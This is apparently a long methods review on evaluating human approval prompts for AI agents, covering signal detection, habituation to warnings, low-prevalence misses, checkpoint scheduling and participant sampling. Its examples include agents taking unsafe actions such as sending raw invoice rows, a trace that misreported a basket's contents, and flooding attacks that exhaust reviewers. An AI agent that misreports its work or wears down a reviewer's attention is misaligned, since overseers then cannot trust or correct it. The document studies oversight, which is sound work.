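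The ratio of 20 is also very uncertain. The study's estimates are compatible with the Ledger causing no extra refusals, in which case any reduction in unsafe approvals is worthwhile. But the break-even ratio at 1% prevalence would be about 137 if the legitimate approval rate fell by 10.9 points, the worst value in its credible interval, and the unsafe approval rate fell by the estimated 7.9 points.

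Teams can use the same method to decide whether to have a prompt at all. Approving everything automatically would let through all 10 unsafe requests and refuse nothing. The log would prevent 6.7 of those approvals but cause 123.8 wrongful refusals, so it is worthwhile only if an unsafe approval is more than about 18 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. Refusing everything would be better than the Ledger only if that ratio were above about 350.

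A single ratio of the harm from a wrong approval to the harm from a wrong refusal hides large differences between actions. If someone wrongly refuses to let an agent send summary totals to an auditor, they may lose a minute sending the email themselves. Wrongly letting it send the raw invoice rows could break a contract, which the team might rate as thousands of times worse. For an unrequested call to the airport, the two errors may be about equally harmful. A study with several kinds of action should therefore calculate the total harm for each kind before adding the totals together.

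The median decision was 5.4 seconds faster with the Ledger than with the log. If the mean saving was the same, 1,000 requests would take about 90 minutes less, which is 5.5 minutes saved for every extra wrongful refusal. In a product where a wrongful refusal takes less time than that to put right, the Ledger would save time overall even if it prevented nothing. But given the uncertainty in the time difference, the saving per extra wrongful refusal could be anywhere from a few seconds to 11 minutes. The total is also uncertain because it depends on the mean saving, and Hossain and colleagues report medians.

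Because costs and prevalence vary, no value of *c* is right everywhere. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about advice from AI systems. A neutral bias works best when the person and the AI are equally accurate, and a tendency to accept advice works better when the AI is more accurate. For approvals, total cost is lowest when the cutoff satisfies:

e^(*c* × d′) = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × (cost of wrongful refusal / cost of unsafe approval)

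For the log group, the left side is 1.75. If half the requests are unsafe, that cutoff is ideal only if a wrongful refusal is 1.75 times as bad as an unsafe approval. If 1% are unsafe, it is ideal if an unsafe approval is about 57 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. A cutoff that is too lenient in a study can therefore be too strict in a product, where unsafe requests are much rarer.

### Testing what people understood

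Comprehension questions test whether people know what an action would do. A denial alone does not reveal this. For an unsafe request, combining the decision with the answers gives four cases:

| | Approved | Denied |
|---|---|---|
| **Understood the action** | The person accepted the breach, or did not think it was one | The person probably recognised the problem |
| **Misunderstood the action** | The display failed to inform them | General caution or luck |

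Only the lower left case is clear evidence that the display needs better information. Participants who understood the action and still approved it often may disagree with the researchers' label.

The questions should require more than copying. The Ledger includes a sentence identifying raw invoice rows as the source of the attachment, so someone could answer "Where did the attachment come from?" by repeating it. A harder question is whether the auditor could now work out what one supplier charged in March. The answer is in neither the log nor the Ledger, but a person who understands the action can infer it. If the Ledger's advantage disappeared on such questions, its higher comprehension score might only show that people found the sentence more easily.

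The questions should come after the decision, because asking about the recipient or the data beforehand points people to the problem. They may still affect decisions on later requests, since participants learn what the researcher will ask. A researcher can limit this by asking about only a few randomly chosen requests, or by leaving all questions until the end for some participants and comparing their approvals with those of the others.

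Asking people why they refused can be as useful as testing them on facts. Chen and colleagues recorded whether each rejection named the criterion that the recommendation broke, and 98% of the correct rejections did. When review excerpts did not state which restaurant they described, about 60% of the wrongful rejections cited that problem. Labelling the excerpts eliminated this reason and sharply reduced wrongful rejections, though some remained. With human participants, similar answers could show whether someone refused a legitimate request because a field was confusing or because they objected on principle.

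People can feel sure that they know what "Allow" permits and still be wrong. Yan asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they clearly understood what each decision allowed or denied. Other ratings covered how hard the process felt, how unsure people were of their choices and whether they would use the interface. Such ratings help to predict whether people will tolerate a design. A study can also test participants' understanding and report how often those who felt that they understood gave wrong answers.

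### Decision time and workload

Decision time runs from the moment the prompt appears until the person answers. A few people leave the screen or read everything twice, which raises the average, so researchers often report the median. They should still report the average when estimating total working time.

A short decision time can mean that the display was clear or that the person didn't read it. In the Ledger study, the conventional prompt led to both the fastest decisions and the most unsafe approvals. Longer times don't guarantee better decisions. Benk and Miller's participants averaged 48.5 seconds with the aid that helped them explore evidence and 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation, but their accuracy did not differ significantly. Researchers should report times separately for approved and denied requests, and for unsafe and legitimate ones. If a card speeds up correct approvals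 of legitimate requests while people spend just as long on unsafe ones, it is probably saving reading time. If it speeds up unsafe approvals most, people may be skipping the evidence.

Workload is how demanding people find the task. The usual measure is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire with six ratings: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, the person's own performance, effort and frustration. The raw version averages the six ratings without weighting them, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

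Participants in the Ledger study filled in the workload questionnaire once, after all 12 requests. The score therefore reflects the whole session, including the researchers' added questions, and cannot show whether unsafe requests were harder than legitimate ones. The conventional prompt had the lowest workload score, but that may be because it gave people little to think about, so the score does not make it the best display. Workload is most useful for comparing displays that lead to similar decisions, and its individual ratings can be more informative than the total. High frustration suggests a badly designed card, whereas high mental demand may only mean that people were working out what the agent had done.

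### Confidence and the Brier score

Confidence matters because people who are sure of a decision have little reason to check it. Their confidence is well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they say that they are 80% sure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

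Hossain and colleagues report Brier scores of 0.164 for the log and 0.143 for the Ledger, and describe the Ledger group's confidence as better calibrated. The scores alone do not support that description, because the Brier score also falls when people make more correct decisions. If a group is right with probability *a*, and everyone always states *a* as their confidence, the expected score is *a*(1 − *a*). The log group was right 77.5% of the time, which gives 0.174, and the Ledger group 80.8%, which gives 0.155. Better decisions alone could therefore account for 0.019 of the 0.021 difference between the reported scores.

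The score is also not very sensitive to overconfidence. If the members of a group are right 80% of the time, they score 0.16 when they always report 80% confidence and 0.17 when they always report 90%. Overconfidence of 10 percentage points therefore changes the score by only 0.01.

Two simpler figures describe calibration more directly. One is average confidence minus the share of correct decisions, which is positive when people are overconfident. The other is average confidence in unsafe approvals, since confidence makes these mistakes harder to catch. A display could improve the overall Brier score while making people more confident in the unsafe approvals they still make.

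### Three studies of agent traces

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found signs of that problem in the last of three studies at Microsoft, each with 12 people. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental agent that works through a web browser and displays a trace, a record of its plan, actions and screenshots. In the second and third studies, participants judged whether a finished answer was correct. This differs from approving an action in advance, but both tasks can require people to find an error in a long record.

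In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once with the existing interface. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent could not find the price for a child, so it estimated one, and only three participants noticed. During a food order, the log listed three items in the basket when there were only two, and the participant believed the log.

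The second study compared three summaries of the trace: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. For right answers, the figures were 92%, 83% and 100%. The same 12 people used all three summaries and scored highest on both kinds of answer with the checklist, which suggests that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones rather than just making them more suspicious. But the tasks differed between summaries, and those for the checklist may have been easier. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show a sensible plan without revealing a mistake in one of its steps.

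The researchers then built an interface that linked the checklist to the full trace. Twelve new participants used both this interface and the original, judging two right and two wrong answers with each. The results use Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, corrected for small samples. Values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 conventionally count as small, medium and large.

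| Outcome | Original interface | New interface | *g* (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time, all answers | 232.9 s | 221.3 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Time, when people found the error | 270.8 s | 229.6 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, all answers (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence, when people missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

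People found errors about 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but they do not seem to have found more of them. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface. Accuracy rose slightly only because participants wrongly rejected two of 24 right answers with the original interface and none with the new one. After the standard correction for extreme rates, those two judgements alone would raise the pooled d′ from 1.38 to 2.15. Very few decisions can therefore change d′ a lot, which is a good reason to publish the counts beside it.

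The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original interface, people who accepted an answer were much more confident when it was right (an average of 5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64), so their doubts were a useful signal. With the new interface, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so their confidence no longer indicated whether the answer was right.

These comparisons come from small subsets, with only 11 missed errors per interface, and the interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero. They also have the same selection problem as approvals at the prompt in Yan's study. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and their tasks across participants, but the errors that people missed with one interface may still differ from those they missed with the other. The result that people found errors faster has the same selection problem.

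The checklist may have caused some of the false confidence. A green tick marked each requirement the agent claimed to have met, and the researchers kept the tick even when the claim was wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest these ticks could have reassured people. A study could test that explanation by removing the ticks for a random half of participants while keeping the links to the evidence.

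## Repeated prompts and rare unsafe actions

All of these measures can change as people answer more prompts. Participants in the Cumulative Consent Ledger study judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Someone who works with an agent every day may answer hundreds of requests and find nothing wrong with any of them.

Serious actions are rare in ordinary work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 355,942 actions from developers' real sessions with coding agents, about 65 for each session that contained any. Only 1,148 (0.3%), or roughly one for every five sessions, matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as deleting a folder and everything in it. The number of unsafe actions may be different, because a developer may have wanted the deletion and an unsafe action may be reversible. But the low rate suggests that people can approve many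 requests before one needs real thought.

### Four explanations for a missed violation

Suppose a person notices the raw invoice rows on Monday morning but approves a similar transfer on Thursday afternoon. At least four processes could explain the lapse.

*Investigation the role of contrast on habituation and sensitisation effects* defines habituation strictly, excluding any decline in response that comes from tired senses or muscles. The first few exposures can instead make people respond more strongly, which is called sensitisation. Attention to a new card could therefore rise over several requests before it falls.

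Fatigue is a loss of capacity after sustained effort. It affects everything the person does, including reading a display they have never seen before.

Learned trust is an expectation based on the agent's record. After 200 legitimate requests, a person has good evidence that the next one is probably legitimate too, so checking less is not always a mistake.

The low-prevalence effect is a tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. It can occur even when people are rested and still looking at every item.

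A decline in attention does not by itself show whether habituation, fatigue or learned trust caused it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich mention a study of four software engineers whose engagement with a coding assistant fell as a task went on, and any of the three could have produced that decline.

Researchers can separate these three by changing one thing just before a test. Every participant first approves 60 legitimate requests from one agent on the same card. The researchers then randomly assign participants to one of five changes and show everyone the same unsafe request.

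| Change before the unsafe request | If habituation is the cause | If fatigue is the cause | If learned trust is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No recovery | No recovery | No recovery |
| Same facts on a card that looks different | Recovery | No recovery | No recovery |
| Break spent on other demanding work | Some recovery | No recovery | No recovery |
| Rest | Some recovery | Recovery | No recovery |
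| New agent, same card | Little recovery | No recovery | Recovery |

Some participants should get a legitimate request at that point instead, because any surprising change could make people more inclined to refuse.

The low-prevalence effect is harder to separate from trust, because an agent that rarely makes unsafe requests also builds up a good record. A study can partly separate them by having participants supervise two agents. Agent A makes only legitimate requests until near the end, when it makes its first unsafe one. Agent B makes many unsafe requests for half the participants and none for the others. If participants catch A's unsafe request more often in the group where B made many, the overall share of unsafe requests probably matters, since A's record was the same in both groups. However, B's behaviour may also make participants suspicious of agents in general.

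Signal detection measures can also help distinguish a low-prevalence effect from habituation and fatigue. A pure low-prevalence effect raises the criterion, *c*, so people need more evidence before they deny a request, but it leaves sensitivity, d′, unchanged. Habituation and fatigue should reduce d′ because people take in less of the display. In practice, someone who stops reading and approves everything changes both measures, so researchers also need to record what people looked at or opened.

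*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports a study that combined gaze, physiological signals and interaction logs from 36 participants as they worked with a coding agent whose output was correct, silently flawed or visibly failing. A visible failure helps test whether inattention comes from learned trust. If people start checking again after one, even though the display is the same and they have been working longer, habituation and fatigue are poor explanations for their earlier inattention. The researchers had previously interviewed or observed 12 people about everyday AI use and found that users often don't notice their own lapses in oversight, so asking participants whether they stayed attentive is a poor substitute for measuring their attention.

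### How quickly people tune out a warning

Much of the evidence on habituation comes from a group of researchers who study security warnings with brain imaging. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues, 2015) compared conventional warnings with polymorphic ones, which repeatedly change their appearance. The researchers used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, and tracked mouse cursor movements. Both measures showed less habituation to the polymorphic warnings.

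*From Warning to Wallpaper* describes two experiments on polymorphic warnings, which change their appearance. In the first, 25 people viewed warnings in a brain scanner, and regions related to attention habituated less to polymorphic warnings than to unchanging ones. The second tested the four designs that most resisted habituation with 80 people on their own computers, using cursor movement as an indirect measure of attention. People again habituated less to the polymorphic warnings.

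In an fMRI experiment that Korka and colleagues review, the brain's response to a warning was already weaker at the second exposure and kept falling with each repetition. It fell more steeply for security warnings than for images of ordinary software. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, another review, cites a study in which the time people spent on a message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 seconds within three exposures.

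Neither result shows that people made worse decisions. People recognise a fixed message faster once they have read it, which may partly explain a weaker brain response. An approval card repeats its labels, but its entries change, so someone who knows the card has a "Data" field must still read the entry each time. A drop in viewing time from 15 seconds to 2 would therefore be more worrying for an approval card than for a fixed message.

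Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, followed people for longer and measured what they did. Their first experiment combined fMRI with eye tracking over a five-day workweek. Attention fell during the week, although it partly recovered between workdays, and polymorphic warnings held attention better throughout. The second was a three-week field experiment with permission warnings on mobile devices. Adherence to the warnings fell substantially over that time, but it fell much more slowly among people who received polymorphic warnings and was still high for them at the end.

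The field experiment is the better guide to approval prompts because it measured decisions over weeks. The imaging results make habituation a more plausible explanation for the decline, but the two experiments did not measure attention and adherence in the same people. BYU Marriott School of Business' press release *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) reports that changing the appearance of warnings led people to attend and adhere to them "20 percent more of the time", but does not say whether that is a relative increase (from 50% to 60%, for example) or a difference in percentage points (from 50% to 70%).

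Polymorphic design is awkward for structured cards because their fixed fields help people find the same fact in the same place. A designer could vary the border, colour or icon and keep the fields in the same order. A factorial experiment could test whether that is enough to hold attention, but it would need repeated requests because a single exposure cannot show any benefit of variation.

### Habits that participants bring with them

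Participants bring habits from earlier prompts into a study. Korka and colleagues describe participants who remembered warnings from one website and applied the same response on another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments, two in the field and one with fMRI, which found that habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. Making warnings look or work differently from notifications reduced the effect. Participants could therefore give less attention to an approval card that resembles a routine notification, even on the agent's first request.

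In *Trained to Accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed how strong these prior habits can be. They tested 12 versions of a consent dialog in a field experiment with about 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The 2 × 2 × 3 factorial design varied features such as the politeness of the request and the button text. People accepted more often when the dialog looked more like a standard software licence agreement. Polite requests and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary reduced consent. The researchers used response times and visits to the help page to distinguish considered decisions from automatic ones, and concluded that years of compulsory licence agreements had trained people to accept.

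That result concerns habit as much as habituation, which Vance and colleagues treat as a separate construct. A habituated person pays less attention to the card, whereas a person with a habit automatically presses "Allow" in response to a cue, such as a box with that button. Changing the card's colour may help with habituation, but interrupting the habit may require changing how people respond. The consent experiment had no unsafe requests, so it can't show which dialogs led to better decisions.

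In *Your Attention Please* (2013), Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested ways to interrupt that response. They designed "attractors" that direct people to the most important field in a dialog. Some only highlighted the field, while others blocked the risky option until, for example, the person had moved the cursor over the text. In two of the three experiments, people visited what seemed to be another company's website and saw a request to install software, with clues that it might be harmful. The attractors that blocked the risky option made people less likely to ignore those clues.

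The third experiment is an especially useful model for agent studies. Participants first saw a series of dialogs in which the highlighted field contained nothing useful. Then the field contained information they needed. People with blocking attractors were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with the ordinary dialog. The same method could test whether people still read the "Data" field on a card after dozens of unremarkable entries. Researchers would also have to count wrongful refusals and lost time, because a forced pause slows down every legitimate request.

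### When the target is rare

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss problems more often when they are rare. It is separate from habituation, which depends on how often people see a display. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools among other objects in images that resembled airport baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

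Wolfe and colleagues later found that the effect came from a change in criterion, not a loss of sensitivity. Such a change can be rational, since the best criterion depends on prevalence, but each missed weapon or leaked file is just as harmful when such events are rare.

The change from 7% to 30% misses is a shift of about 0.95 on the normal scale used for d′ and *c*. By a rough calculation, if approvals shifted by the same amount and d′ did not change, the unsafe approval rate would rise from 24.2% to about 60% with the Consent Ledger and from 32.5% to about 69% with the chronological log. Approval of legitimate requests would rise to about 98% with either display.

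The difference between the two displays would be about 9 percentage points, close to the original 8.3, so a study with many unsafe requests might rank displays correctly but still greatly underestimate how many violations people approve. This assumes that both groups shift equally. Finding a tool in an image is also a different task from comparing an attachment with an instruction, so the size of the shift for approvals is unknown.

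### What a 20-minute session cannot measure

At 36 seconds per request, midway between the median times for the log and the Ledger, a 20-minute session fits 33 requests. If half are unsafe, the participant encounters a violation about every 72 seconds. The session is too short for them to answer hundreds of prompts, and the frequent violations keep them checking.

Extending the trend from those 33 requests would not solve the problem. Participants are still learning the task, so practice may improve their decisions while habituation worsens them, and the two effects could cancel out and leave the trend flat. A single sitting also leaves out the overnight recovery that Vance and colleagues observed between workdays.

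A display's advantage can also change with repetition. If a card does better than a log partly because it is new, the gap may close after a week. If it does better because it is quicker to read, the gap may widen as people become less willing to work through the log. Researchers therefore need to estimate the benefit at several points:

benefit after *n* prompts = unsafe approval rate with log after *n* prompts − unsafe approval rate with card after *n* prompts

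Trial order affects these estimates. If every participant sees the easiest violation first and the hardest last, the unsafe approval rate will rise during the session even if nobody becomes less attentive. Researchers can rotate the requests so that each appears equally often in every position. Even then, catching one violation may make a person more careful with later requests. Responses to the first unsafe request are therefore the best measure of ordinary attention, since later responses partly reflect how people react to catching a violation.

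### The cost of longer studies

Researchers have several ways to make a study more like prolonged use, and all of them collect fewer informative decisions per hour. The table compares them for two displays. It assumes true unsafe approval rates of 32.5% and 24.2%, an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, and 36 seconds per request. It also assumes a correlation of 0.2 between unsafe-request decisions by the same person. With *m* such decisions per person, the number of people needed for each display is about:

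455 × [1 + 0.2 × (*m* − 1)] / *m*

| Design | Requests per person | Unsafe requests per person | People per display | Total working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short session, 50% unsafe | 12 | 6 | 152 | 36 hours |
| Run-in of 48 legitimate requests, then 12 with half unsafe | 60 | 6 | 152 | 182 hours |
| Constant prevalence of 10% | 60 | 6 | 152 | 182 hours |
| Constant prevalence of 2% | 300 | 6 | 152 | 912 hours |
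| One unsafe request after 59 legitimate ones | 60 | 1 | 455 | 546 hours |
| Five days of 60 requests, one unsafe each day | 300 | 5 | 164 | 984 hours |

These figures leave out training, questionnaires and differences between scenarios. They also overstate the time saved, because people would spend less than 36 seconds on each request if they became habituated.

A long run-in of benign actions is the easiest way to build up repetition and trust. Its weakness is that the prevalence of violations then jumps to 50%. Once people catch the first violation, much of the effect of the run-in may disappear, and the remaining five decisions resemble those in a short session.

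Randomising prevalence is the only option in the table that estimates the effect of rarity, because different groups see different shares of unsafe requests. Running the short session and both constant-prevalence designs would take about 1,130 hours. Six unsafe requests are spread over 300 prompts at 2% prevalence but only 12 at 50%, so researchers who want to separate rarity from repetition should compare groups at the same prompt number, such as the sixtieth.

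Showing each participant a single unsafe request late in the session avoids the problem of discovery, because no earlier violation has alerted them. This design yields only one informative decision per person, so it needs three times as many people as the run-in with six unsafe requests. Researchers can also use it to estimate how approvals change with repetition, by randomly assigning a third of participants to see the request after 5 prompts, a third after 30 and a third after 100, then comparing the groups. Estimating whether that change differs between two displays would require a much larger sample.

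Multi-day studies are the only designs here that include overnight recovery and the return to a familiar card the next morning, but some participants drop out. If 20% left before the end, researchers would need to recruit about 205 people for each display instead of 164. If one display caused more people to quit, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable.

Early in design, the short session is still a reasonable way to eliminate cards that people misunderstand. To claim that a card protects people during routine use, researchers need at least the single late request, and preferably also a smaller multi-day study of the card that performed best.

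Some of these methods could also help in products. Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep a suitable criterion when targets became rare again. A product could insert occasional harmless test requests and tell people whether they answered correctly. The extra prompts might cause habituation, so studies would need to test for that.

### Choosing when an agent should ask

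The number of prompts is often a design choice, and researchers can randomise it as they do the display. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) developed a model to determine when an agent should stop and ask a person to confirm its work. Asking after every step takes time, but if the agent asks only at the end, a person who finds an error must trace it through the whole task, and the agent must redo everything after the error.

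The model compares possible checkpoints by the total time they are expected to take. If the person last confirmed step *i* and the next checkpoint is at step *j*, the expected time is:

*T*(*i*, *j*) = confirmation time + P(no error) × *R*(*j*) + Σ P(first error at step *m*) × [diagnosis + correction + redoing + *R*(*m* − 1)]

The sum covers every step from *i* + 1 to *j*, and *R*(*k*) is the shortest expected time from step *k* to the end. The algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from each position. In a simulated 16-step task, it placed a checkpoint after nearly every step when the agent got at most 70% of steps right. When the agent got 99% right, it placed only one checkpoint, at the end.

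Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people, who monitored simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a check at the end. Intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by 2% when it came midway, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

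Every task in these comparisons contained an error. Participants also had one error-free trial so that they would not always expect a mistake, but six of their seven trials still contained errors. When a task has no error, extra checks only add time. If they added 12 seconds, roughly the penalty for a late error, the schedules in the study would save time only if more than about a quarter of tasks contained an error. The model would schedule fewer checks as agents improved, so this threshold applies only to the schedules that participants used.

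The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, too short to show how people respond after weeks of checkpoints. Also, in the model, a person who checks a step always recognises whether it is correct, but participants in the researchers' preliminary study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. A version of the model for approval prompts would need a detection rate that can fall as the number of prompts rises.

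It would also need to account for losses other than time. Zhou and colleagues measure time and assume that the agent can redo its work, but nobody can take back an email that has reached the wrong person. They suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy. Otherwise, a reliable agent could send the raw invoice rows first and ask for confirmation afterwards.

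### Fewer prompts and fewer violations

If the share of unsafe actions people detect depends on how many prompts they see, prompting them more often can make them less safe. In this invented example, an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them unsafe, and software chooses which of the 1,000 need approval.

| Actions that need approval | Unsafe actions shown to the person | Unsafe approval rate | Unsafe actions that run |
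|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 10 | 60% | 6.0 |
| The 100 that look riskiest | 8 | 30% | 4.4 |
| The 10 that look riskiest | 4 | 15% | 6.6 |

The middle policy lets two unsafe actions run without a prompt, but people approve only 2.4 of the other eight. The last policy has the lowest approval rate for unsafe actions, yet it lets the largest number run because six never trigger a prompt. A study that varies the number of prompts must therefore count every unsafe action that runs, with or without a prompt, as Yan's did.

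Turan models a reviewer who tires and similarly finds that too many approval requests can reduce safety. He also considers flooding attacks, in which an attacker triggers many requests to exhaust the reviewer's attention. Limiting the number of prompts offers some protection. The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, which researchers would have to measure in experiments with people.

Grouping actions for review is another way to reduce the number of prompts. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists batch review as an oversight method. The agent finishes a logical unit of work, then shows all the changes together so the person can judge related actions side by side. This could help with the auditor request, where the problem is how the steps connect. But one careless approval covers the whole batch, and the method suits only changes that take effect after the review or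 that people can reverse.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 participants supervise agents on live websites under four oversight strategies. The strategies differed in how the person and agent divided the work and how closely the person was involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under plan-based strategies, but the gains were not as strong in people's ability to intervene successfully once a problematic action was visible. No strategy was best on every subjective measure.

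The result separates two ways of reducing harm:

P(uncorrected problem) = P(problem occurs) × P(person fails to correct it, given that it occurs)

Suppose problems occur in 40% of tasks under one strategy and 20% under another, and people correct half of them under both. The share of tasks with an uncorrected problem falls from 20% to 10%, although people are no better at catching problems. An experiment that shows everyone the same scripted requests holds constant how often problems occur, so it would find no difference between these strategies. An experiment that reports only the final share would find the benefit, but readers could wrongly attribute it to better decisions at the prompt.

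Correction rates on live tasks are hard to compare because a plan may prevent the obvious problems and leave only the subtle ones, which would make people look worse at correcting them. Researchers can add the same few scripted problems to every strategy and compare correction on those, and use the unscripted part of each task to measure how often problems arise. The interviews and comments that Chen and colleagues collected suggest that correction is difficult even when people have the controls they need, because participants had to recognise during the task when their judgement was needed.

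## Choosing participants, scenarios and sample size

An approval experiment samples both people, from everyone who might use the agent, and requests, from all those the agent might make. If 500 people judge the same three requests, the results are good evidence about those requests but very weak evidence about the agent's other actions. Having ten colleagues judge 300 varied requests covers more of the agent's actions but gives weak evidence about other users.

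Researchers should therefore name both populations when they report a result. Many use a convenience sample, made up of people who are easy to reach. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), a review, advises them to state which population the estimate is for and not to describe "350 crowdworkers" as "users". Researchers acknowledge this limitation more often than they address it. *Human Factors in Security Research* (2021), which reviewed studies from 2008 to 2018, found that 30 studies of ordinary users and 24 of experts discussed how far their results generalised, but researchers took steps to improve generalisability in only seven of each kind.

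### Matching participants to the agent's users

The right participants depend on who will use the agent.

| Participants | Agents they suit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Consumer agents for travel, shopping or email | Often know more about technology than the public, and some answer with AI |
| Volunteers | Early tests of consumer agents | Often share the researchers' interests or social circles |
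| Developers | Coding agents | Scarce, expensive and hard to verify |
| Domain professionals | Agents for accounting, medicine or law | Few are available, so estimates are imprecise |

Crowd workers do small paid tasks through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk). Unpaid volunteers, like those in the Consent Ledger study, have less reason to fake their answers, but people who respond to a post about AI agents may be unusually interested in them. None of Yan's participants worked in software, so they suit a study of a consumer assistant but would be a poor choice for testing a coding agent's prompts.

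Professional knowledge can improve or impair participants' judgment of an agent's action. An accountant may notice that report.csv contains more than totals. But because external auditors often inspect individual invoices, an accountant may instead consider the transfer normal and approve it. Someone without that experience may apply the instruction literally. If both kinds of people will use the product, researchers should recruit enough of each to report their results separately.

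### How online samples differ from the public

Two studies compared online samples with probability samples, in which everyone in a population has a chance of selection. In *How Well Do My Results Generalize?*, Redmiles, Kross and colleagues asked 480 MTurk workers and 428 members of a commercial web panel the same security questions that 3,000 Americans had answered by telephone in 2015. The MTurk workers' answers were slightly closer to the telephone answers than the panel's were, except among people who were 50 or older or had no education beyond high school.

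That result no longer held in February 2022, when Tang, Birrell and Lerner put 30 questions from a national Pew Research Center survey to three online samples of 800 people (*Replication*, 2022). Two samples came from Prolific, one balanced by age, sex and ethnicity and the other by gender only, and the third came from MTurk. The table shows the total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change for a sample to match the Pew results.

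| Type of question | Prolific, representative | Prolific, gender-balanced | MTurk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, mainly social media use | 22% | 27% | 41% |
| Experiences | 7% | 6% | 27% |
| Knowledge of security and privacy | 23% | 24% | 30% |
| Perceptions | 5% | 5% | 30% |
| Beliefs | 7% | 8% | 15% |
| All questions | 13% | 14% | 29% |

Prolific participants resembled the public in their opinions and experiences but knew more about security. On one knowledge question, 86.6% of the gender-balanced sample answered correctly, compared with 62.6% of the Pew sample. The representative sample was hardly closer to the Pew sample overall, although it cost more than the gender-balanced one ($2,784 compared with $1,600) and took longer to collect (49 hours compared with 2.5). It included more older people, with 12% aged 65 or over compared with 2% of the gender-balanced sample.

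Neither study tested approvals, but better-informed participants would probably approve fewer unsafe actions. The comparison between displays could also be wrong if a card helps some people more than others. If it reduced unsafe approvals by 5 percentage points among people who can answer that knowledge question and by 15 points among everyone else, the average reduction would be 6.3 points in the Prolific sample and 8.7 points in the Pew sample.

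Researchers can correct for such a gap by weighting, which gives underrepresented participants more influence. Weighting by demographics alone may not be enough. Redmiles and colleagues found that it did not significantly improve their MTurk results, and they suspected that internet skill explained the remaining differences. It also did not significantly improve Tang and colleagues' Prolific results. An approval study could include a few of the Pew knowledge questions and estimate the display's effect separately for people with high and low scores.

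### Answers from AI systems

Online participants can now ask a chatbot to answer for them. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) examined seven surveys and found a higher share of AI-generated answers in those conducted after 2022. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) found that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowd workers had noticed some written by AI. Among those with more than five years' experience, 60% had noticed them, so less experienced researchers may have missed some. Recruiting specialists does not avoid the problem, since *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) describes AI-generated answers in two surveys run on Prolific.

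Suspected AI use by participants seems to depend heavily on the recruitment platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people about privacy in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use if someone copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted it. In the standard version of the survey, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk. The Prolific figure is 4 of 50 people, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 19%. Nobody knows how many of the suspicions were correct.

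Passing an attention check no longer shows that a person answered. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys*, Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026) built an agent that could fill in a test survey through a browser. They ran it 600 times with three small language models, and it passed the attention checks on both question pages every time.

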